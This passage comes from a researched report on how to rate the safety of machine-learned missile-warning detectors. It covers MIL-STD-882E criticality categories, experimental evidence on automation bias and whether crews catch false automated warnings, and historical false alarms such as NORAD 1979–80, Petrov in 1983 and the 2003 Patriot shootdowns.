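The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities have engineers ask what would happen if a function was unavailable, malfunctioned, ran out of sequence or ran at the wrong time. If these failures differ in severity, the function takes the most severe rating. A detector whose false alarms were catastrophic would be rated catastrophic even if its late alarms did little harm.

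Engineers must also use the unmitigated severity, which is the harm that would follow if nothing reduced it. In aviation, an expected crew response can reduce a fault's severity from catastrophic to major, but under the military scheme the crew can lower the index only through the control category.

For that category, the joint authorities call an accurate assessment "imperative" and tell engineers to consider the system's complexity, autonomy and authority to command. They give a rule for choosing between two severity categories that both seem to fit, but no such rule for this one. An engineer who can't decide between categories 2 and 3 for a missile-warning detector has to argue the case to the programme's safety working group.

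A programme may change the category definitions if it justifies the change and gets approval. For example, the Space and Missile Systems Center adapted the standard to its own systems in *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019). Under the department's guidance, a changed matrix should still require at least as much work as the original. The joint authorities acknowledge that budgets and schedules may influence such changes, and warn that this will probably increase the risk.

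### What does military guidance add for machine learning?

MIL-STD-882E has no rules specific to machine learning. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, confirmed this a few weeks after the change notice. He quotes the cover letter of MIL-STD-882F, a January 2021 draft revision, as describing the existing guidance on machine learning and AI as "woefully lacking". The drafters planned a separate criticality matrix and index for AI but had not finished either.

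By October 2024, a working group had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, according to DeLuca and Vega. The group was still considering whether to recommend revising the standard, replacing it with a civilian one or doing some mixture of the two. The Air Force will publish MIL-STD-882F only if the group recommends a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approves it.

Other guidance fills part of the gap. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) describes what aircraft programmes can expect when they adapt certification requirements for AI, but it doesn't cover ground-based warning centres. Green also describes fourteen tasks that Nagy developed for the Navy, covering an AI function's requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. Each task includes questions for judging the function's safety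 and reliability, and which tasks developers carry out depends on how much confidence they need.

The existing index is a particular problem for learned software. Index 1 requires the work for index 2 plus code analysis, including condition-by-condition tests like those for aviation's level A. Nagy and Sivapragasam think this work would probably be impossible for a machine-learned function, so they recommend reducing the software's autonomy until it reaches category 3. They warn that this is difficult when the AI is the only system that reviews the data, a description that fits the filter and the merged verdict.

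If a programme rates its learned detector at index 1 and can't finish the code analysis, it has to record a High risk, and an authorised official has to decide whether to accept it. At index 2, the code analysis is no longer required, so omitting it creates no such record. This gives the programme a strong incentive to describe the crew as an independent safeguard. Smith suggests operator verification as one way to lower the category and save resources on tasks such as code analysis. This is good engineering if the operator can verify the result, but it could also lead a programme to add a person who merely confirms what the software reports.

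### Independence without a measure

Category 3 depends on independent safeguards, but the department's list of definitions doesn't include "independent" or give a test for whether a person's check is independent of the software. Two engineers could assess the same crew and screen and reach different indices, and nothing in the standard would show which was right.

Optional guidance in the standard's Appendix B rates a software defect by how many independent interlocks "or human actions" remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is Low if three remain, Medium if two remain, and Serious if one remains. If no independent interlock would prevent the mishap, the risk is High.

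If a defect made the detector report a false attack, the warning crew, the senior commanders and the national leader would each have to accept the report before a launch. These appear to be three human actions, which would make the risk Low. But if all three parties rely on the same merged verdict, their decisions may amount to one check, which would make the risk Serious, or to none, which would make it High. The standard's wording doesn't make clear whether only the interlocks have to be independent or the human actions do too.

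Smith's method comes closer to a measurement. He uses a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of the failures leading to an accident. Like the joint authorities, he sets the software's failure probability to 1, so that the result shows how much protection remains when the software is wrong. He then uses the result as a rule of thumb for the category:

| Probability of the accident once the software has failed | Suggested category |
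|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| Between 10⁻³ and 1 | 1 or 2, after further analysis |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ | 2 |
| 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ | 3 |

Smith assumes that an operator makes one error in 1,000 attempts. If a crew accepted one false report in 1,000, the accident probability would be 10⁻³, which suggests category 2. At HSE's usual figure of one failure in ten, the engineer would still have to choose between categories 1 and 2. Reaching category 3 through human checks alone would take three independent checks at Smith's error rate, or eight at HSE's. By this test, one crew checking a detector does not justify category 3, however well trained the crew is.

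The thresholds are not precise because they follow from Smith's assumed failure rates. Multiplying those rates also assumes that the failures are independent, which the engineer needs to establish. A crew that rarely errs otherwise might still accept nearly every false report if it sees only the detector's verdict, and the result would then point to category 1.

The standard does give a sceptical reviewer some grounds for objection. The Department of Defense requires programmes to validate the effectiveness of every safeguard they select, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. A programme that relied on its crew to reject false alarms would therefore need evidence that the crew could reject them. The department also places procedures and training in the least effective group of safeguards, and says that programmes should avoid relying on that group alone for catastrophic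 or critical hazards. Under this ranking, a separate radar feed would be a stronger safeguard than another training course.

None of this sets a minimum for independence. Category 3 could borrow one from the NRC's common-cause criterion for manual backups in nuclear plants.

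## How often do people catch a wrong automated warning?

HSE's figure of one failure in ten and Smith's figure of one error in a thousand are assumptions, not measurements of how people respond to false warnings. Psychologists have studied those responses since the 1990s, mostly in simulators. The groups they tested accepted wrong automated advice at rates ranging from about one time in twelve to every time. That range is too wide to provide a single number for a safety case, but some of the differences between the groups are easy to explain.

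### Omission, commission and two kinds of trust

Automation bias, or following automated advice instead of checking it, leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. In a warning centre, missing a real launch because the detector did not report it would be an omission error, and treating a false report as an attack would be a commission error.

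Complacency is a related but narrower problem, in which an operator stops watching a system closely because it has always seemed to work. Complacency often leads to automation bias, but an attentive operator can also show the bias by looking at a gauge that contradicts the computer and finding a reason to dismiss the reading.

People can also trust automation too little. After many false alarms, they may respond slowly or not at all (the cry-wolf effect). Algorithm aversion is a broader reluctance to take a machine's advice, even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct output from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

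People show trust in a warning system through two behaviours. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. Students in their study tracked a target while an imperfect alarm monitored some gauges for them. Misses mainly reduced reliance, so the students checked the gauges more themselves. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

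A missile-warning crew sees every false alarm but may never learn of a missed launch, so it could spend years relying fully on a detector that has a blind spot.

### The first experiments

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published the best-known test on professionals, *Automation Bias*, in 1998. They put 25 airline pilots, all used to highly automated cockpits, in a flight simulator and made the automation fail. Some failures, such as a change of altitude or heading that did not load properly, showed only on the ordinary displays. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures.

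The simulator also produced a false message that an engine was on fire, while the engine's instruments read normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire, although there had been none. If an investigator asked pilots with such false memories whether they had checked the message, they would sincerely give the wrong answer.

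The pilots may have been sensible to act on weak evidence, because an airliner can usually land safely after losing one engine and an uncontrolled fire could destroy it. But they also said in a questionnaire that a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire, so they apparently believed they should check such a message before acting, which they did not do.

This experiment had no comparison group without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one that did, which her group published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press buttons when gauges entered a red zone or their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

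Skitka told the students with the aid that it could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

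The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the real figure was 94%.

The aid still improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Someone judging by the overall score alone would have recommended the aid and missed the new errors, which are the ones that matter most for a missile-warning detector.

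### Does a second person help?

Warning crews and cockpits have more than one person, so a colleague might catch the mistake. Skitka's group tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the results in 2000. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid did not announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Across all the students, omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six (31%) and commission errors 3.25 out of six (54%).

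Two people checking independently should have done much better. If each accepts a wrong instruction 54% of the time and either can stop it, both should accept it only about 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54). For omissions, the rate should fall from 31% to about 10%. The experiment was large enough to detect improvements of that size but could have missed a small one. The members of a pair evidently did not check independently. They watched the same screen and used the same aid, and people in groups often put in less effort because they expect someone else to do the work.

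In a companion NASA simulation, published in 2001, professional pilots flew in two-person crews. Skitka writes that automation bias remained a problem there too. The simulation shows that a professional crew can share the bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the second pilot reduced it.

These results weaken the case for judging a check by how many people perform it. A second person would help more if that person had different information, or had to form a view before hearing the first person's.

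### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

The early experiments used ordinary computer messages. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) studied the same question using AI and a military task. Its subjects were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They first gave an answer, then in most rounds received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice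 was right or wrong.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, people with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Harder rounds raised switching on AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, but describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by only 1.7 points.

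Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always an error. The drop from 25% to 16% might reflect better judgement among people who know AI well, or only more confidence in their first answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, this time looking at errors. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3% of the rounds where it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, background in AI, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

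Both percentages probably understate how much the advice influenced people. Kahn and colleagues counted an error only when someone changed an answer, so they left out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If those scores carried over to the real rounds, cadets who started with the right answer gave it up about 11% of the time (8.3 ÷ 0.77), and members of the public did so about 35% of the time (18.2 ÷ 0.52). This correction is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

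The cadets' result is the most relevant to a warning crew, and Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest that military education and training with AI caused the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, and they took part three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. All participants worked under time pressure, so the experiment can't show how much it worsens the bias. The experiment also covers only commission errors.

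### What the remedies achieved

Only one of the three kinds of training in the experiment with pairs helped. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must check them, and some learned about automation bias, including the two errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May check | 3.84 | 64% |
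| Must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Taught about automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Teaching students about the bias cut commission errors by a third, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect for a short lesson. Telling them to check had no reliable effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. No version of the training reduced omission errors. A warning centre would therefore have little reason to assume that its crew verifies warnings just because its procedures say "crew must verify".

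Experiencing real failures seems to work better than being warned about them. In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and some of them encountered faulty diagnoses during training. Those students later checked the automation more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate commission errors. Failures also affect people's behaviour more strongly than a run of successes does. This suggests simulator training could help, though the effect may fade over years of uneventful shifts.

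The evidence on accountability is mixed. In another experiment in 2000, Skitka's group found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. But Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made airline pilots accountable. The pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this may reflect the kind of pilot they were more than the effect of accountability. Professional pilots answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter can add little accountability. The same is probably true of officers on a nuclear warning shift.

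The case for showing people the raw data is stronger, at least in a written exercise. Skitka gave 70 students a scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges pointed to a fault in the other. The students made 18 choices between the computer and the gauges, knowing each time how reliable each was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01. They mostly chose the more reliable source, whether or not it was the computer.

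Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the other evidence, not because they look at it and discount it. Later experiments found that some people did not check, some saw the contradictory information and dismissed it, and others looked at it without taking it in. Putting a radar picture beside the detector's verdict would therefore solve less of the problem than Skitka's conclusion suggests. The contradiction is also easier to miss on a busy screen than in a written scenario with no deadline.

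Explaining an AI's prediction does not reliably help people catch its errors either. The AI Frontiers article *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that access to AI tools can make people perform much worse in safety-critical work. In one experiment, which Morey, Rayo and Woods published in 2025, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. They saw the AI's prediction, an explanation of it, or both. Every version improved their judgement when the AI was most accurate and harmed it when the AI was most misleading.

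Telling people how uncertain the advice is may help those who know how to use that information. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the matched group from the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Those descriptions applied to the adviser in general, but a crew needs to know whether a particular report is doubtful, and a learned detector can assign high confidence to a wrong report when an event is unlike anything in its training data.

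The remaining remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, which may be one reason their error rates were so much lower than those of Skitka's students. But neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first. Fogliato and colleagues made that comparison in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the step did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

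Independence is still worth having in a warning centre, because the crew is there to provide a separate check. One officer could assess the raw satellite and radar data without seeing the detector's result, while a colleague handled the result. This would avoid a delay and address the problem with pairs, but it can't work if the detector merges the data before anyone sees them.

### Would an expert crew do better?

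Defenders of human mitigation credit can reasonably reply that students playing a simple game for course credit have no expertise and nothing at stake, whereas a missile-warning crew is selected, drilled and supervised. They expect such a crew, which knows that sensors produce false alarms, to be suspicious of a surprising report.

Some field evidence suggests that professionals can work well with a very unreliable alarm. Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts of possible mid-air conflicts at American air traffic control centres in 2009. About 45% of the alerts were false, yet the researchers found no sign that controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers had often seen the conflict developing and acted before the alert.

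But the controllers could do this because they followed the traffic themselves all day, so the alerts were about things they were already watching. A warning crew that knows the sky mostly through the detector lacks that advantage, however expert it is.

Expertise seems to protect people much less when they have no independent picture of the situation. The airline pilots were experts, and all who received the false fire message acted on it. A later pilot simulation found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the experts misgraded more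 than half of the mammograms in front of them.

The conditions of the experiments seem to matter at least as much as the people in them.

| People tested | Gave their own answer first? | Other work at the same time? | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, false fire message (Mosier and colleagues) | No | Flying the simulator | 100% |
| Students, usual training (Skitka) | No | Following a target | 64% |
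| Students taught about automation bias (Skitka) | No | Following a target | 43% |
| Young university-educated public (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes | No | 18% |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes | No | 8% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and the last two count only changed answers. Still, the two lowest rates come from people who had already formed a view and had nothing else to do. Even the cadets' results do not establish HSE's figure of one in ten, because the 95% confidence interval for their rate is 4.4% to 12.1%, so the true rate could be above or below that figure.

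Expecting false alarms also has a price. A crew can reject more false reports either by getting better at telling them from true ones or by becoming harder to convince. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, separates the two. In its simplest form, the crew's ability to tell true from false is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real attacks that the crew accepts, F is the share of false reports that it accepts, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Suppose that a crew accepts 90% of real attacks and 40% of false reports. Its d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. If training only makes the crew more suspicious, d′ stays the same. Getting false acceptances down to 10% would then mean accepting just 60% of real attacks, because 0.25 − (−1.28) is also about 1.5. The crew would have traded one catastrophic error for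 another.

The cadets may have been better at spotting wrong advice, or just more reluctant to change their minds. Overall, they switched answers only about half as often as the public, and they also followed wrong advice about half as often, as one would expect from reluctance alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that the two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice. That would suggest discernment, except that the figure apparently includes people who kept an answer that already agreed with the advice. The experimenters acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

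People presumably follow wrong automation far more often in the laboratory than in real operations in most industries. If automation failed on airliners as often as it did in the simulator, and pilots followed it as often when it was wrong, accidents would be common. Experimenters have to pack many failures into an hour, use simplified displays and give people little time to learn the system. Real crews also have procedures, colleagues elsewhere and a strong wish to survive.

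However, operational crews might catch a smaller share of errors than Skitka's students did, because they see errors less often. The aid in Skitka's experiments was wrong on 12 events in 100, so the students had regular reminders that it could fail. An operational detector might go for years without a serious error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A better detector would produce fewer false reports, but its crew might catch a smaller share of them. The human mitigation credit that engineers measured with an early, error-prone version therefore might not apply to its replacement.

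No public figures seem to exist for how often missile-warning crews accept a false report, though armed forces presumably score their crews in exercises. There is little other evidence from which to estimate a rate. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, but their military examples are Army and Navy air defence incidents. Those crews had to decide whether to fire at something nearby, often within seconds or a few minutes, whereas a missile-warning crew judges whether a distant launch is the start of a nuclear attack.

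## How have crews handled false missile warnings?

The record of past false alarms is the nearest substitute for test results on missile-warning crews. In every publicly known case, somebody rejected the alarm before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. How they rejected it matters as much as the outcome, because a learned detector could remove some of the evidence they used.

### Sorting thousands of signals

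The fullest records come from the United States in 1979 and 1980. Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD, the US–Canadian command that ran missile warning from a mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and its backup in Maryland.

When something suspicious appeared, the duty officers held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have included the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counts how often each type of conference took place.

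| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Many of the routine conferences dealt with natural phenomena that resembled the heat of a rocket, or with changes to the sensors. The Soviet Union also made about 50 to 60 test launches a year, according to a 1980 memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them, so they had regular practice with real signals that did not come from an attack. A crew that saw only the conclusions of a very accurate detector would get much less practice.

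One of the four threat assessments began before dawn on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979) described it in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* to his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The duty officers considered making the call but did not.

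The radar had tracked an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The high confidence was misplaced, and the officers avoided a bigger alarm partly by not following the procedure exactly. In a chemical plant, an operator gets credit for a response that is "simple, obvious and invariant", but that kind of response would have sent this false alarm further up the chain of command.

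Another threat assessment took place in March 1980, after the Soviet Union launched several missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The possible landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the call ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. By then the president's emergency command aircraft had started to roll. The officers mainly needed a few more minutes of tracking data.

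### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, the screens at all four command posts showed a mass attack by about 1,400 Soviet missiles. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) notes that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

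The picture itself gave the officers little reason to doubt it, because its designers had meant it to look like an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes it as showing the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. A local glitch seemed unlikely, since all four posts had the same picture.

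But some sensors had direct lines to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon that did not pass through NORAD's computers. An official report published by the National Security Archive found that officers at both places noticed, within 60 seconds, anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. Inconsistencies also began to appear at NORAD after about a minute. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers reviewed the raw satellite data, checked with the early-warning radars, and found no sign of an attack from either. NORAD took about eight minutes to reach its formal conclusion.

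By then, missile crews had gone on heightened alert, bomber crews had gone to their aircraft and at least ten fighters had taken off. The president's emergency command aircraft had also taken off, without the president. Nobody called a missile attack conference. When Senator Hart asked why the president had not heard about the alarm at the time, NORAD's officers replied that almost from the start they had considered it very likely to be false.

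NORAD later moved its testing to a separate facility that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident, but the request failed for lack of funds.

A direct line to the sensor would not expose every error of this kind. A document published by the National Security Archive describes another case, in which an operator's mistake caused a satellite ground station in Australia to transmit test data as real. The data entered at the sensor's end of the chain, so a direct line could have carried it too. The test team recognised the error, presumably because it knew that a test was under way.

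### The faulty chip of 1980

The alarms of the following summer were much less convincing. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. This first happened on 28 May 1980, when Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took any action.

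The chip failed again at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, while the other posts showed none. Within two minutes, the command ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes, its display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

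Air Force personnel later told Senate investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were receiving different information. The lack of detections was especially easy to notice because the same display boards showed both the computer's output and the sensor indications.

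Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other precautions. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no attack.

NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June while trying to find its cause. A new software check did not catch the error immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD quickly said it had no confidence in the displays. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) recorded that the officers settled the matter without a threat assessment conference, although GAO later listed the incident as one.

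Before these incidents, NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending to the other posts. NORAD added a display that showed this and stopped using the attack format for test messages. Strategic Air Command had previously ordered its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Its new orders required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first.

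Defence secretary Brown wrote in his memo that his confidence in the computers had weakened but that the "human safeguards" had worked well. He also worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater questioned whether the controllers, who had recognised the bad data, would have coped if a real attack had followed while they were still looking for the source of the bad data.

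Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely because 2,200 fits the June 1980 fault, which produced 2s.

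### Petrov and the five missiles

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 is much less well documented. Most of the public account comes from interviews that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, gave years later. He was in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, a new system of warning satellites. Oko reported the launch of one American missile and then four more.

The journalist David Hoffman interviewed Petrov for *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999), in The Washington Post. Petrov decided after about five minutes that the reports were false and told his superiors so. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed its report. But the radars could not have detected missiles from the American launch sites that early, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence of a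 false alarm when he made his decision.

He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false. He also thought it lucky that he was on duty, because his colleagues had purely military educations and had learned to obey orders. The result may have depended on which people were present, as with the two Lion Air crews who faced the same fault on successive days.

Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds (UPI, 2019). The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so a rocket's exhaust would stand out against the dark of space. That night the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up in a way the designers had not allowed for. A learned detector could make a similar mistake if its training data lacked that alignment. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) use the incident to illustrate the danger of false alarms from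 immature or insufficiently tested systems in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

### When Patriot crews believed the computer

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system accepted wrong classifications during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

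Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the first case in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for this class covered many missiles from around the world and were broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's identification transponder did not answer the battery's query, probably because of a fault, so the only available cross-check seemed to support the classification.

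The battery crew had about a minute to decide. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace. The inquiry found that the crew was fully trained, but that the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

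The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq fired few ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low error rate could produce a fatal mistake. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

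John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews for many years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he blamed uncritical trust in automation and training that relied too much on routine drills. He argued that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. He also doubted that better training alone would solve the problem, because people are bad at staying alert for hours while a machine does nearly all the work.

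These crews had an urgent message, a trained response and little other information to look at. Their situation was more like that of the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in Mosier's experiment than that of the officers at NORAD.

### What did the crews rely on?

The missile-warning crews rejected their false alarms, perhaps because sensors contradicted each other, the report was implausible, political tension was low, or the crews already had reasons to distrust the system. The Tornado case is a useful comparison.

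| Case | Other sensors contradicted the report | Report looked implausible | Political tension | Earlier reason for distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Yes, within minutes | No | Strained, but no open crisis | Minor false signals were common |
| June 1980 | Yes, from the start | Yes | High after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Yes, the alarm of November 1979 |
| September 1983 | Not in time to settle it | Yes, only five missiles | Very high | Yes, the system was new |
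| Tornado, March 2003 | No | No | War | Little, since training encouraged trust |

Low tension is the weakest explanation. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm. A secret 1990 review for the US president concluded that American actions in 1983 might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Low tension may still have helped in 1979, when no crisis made a sudden attack seem likely.

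Distrust probably helped Petrov, but it is a poor safeguard to design for because it would also make a crew slower to accept a true warning.

In June 1980, a faulty chip produced random 2s, and the implausible numbers exposed the fault almost immediately. A learned detector is less likely to make that kind of mistake because it is trained on what real attacks are supposed to look like. Its false reports could be more like the simulation of November 1979, when the officers had to look for evidence beyond what their screens showed.

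### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

Military engineers call the combination of infrared satellites and radars dual phenomenology, because the two detect different physical signs of a missile. Hart and Goldwater describe it as a critical feature of the American system's design. Each sensor provides a check on the other, since sunlit cloud that triggers a satellite warning produces no radar track, and an old rocket body that triggers a radar warning produces no launch plume.

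A simple calculation shows how powerful it can be. Suppose that the satellites and the radars each produce a false picture of an attack once a year, that each false picture lasts ten minutes, and that the two are independent. They overlap only if one begins within ten minutes of the other, which gives a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected rate of overlap is

1 per year × 20 / 525,600 ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year

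or about once in 26,000 years.

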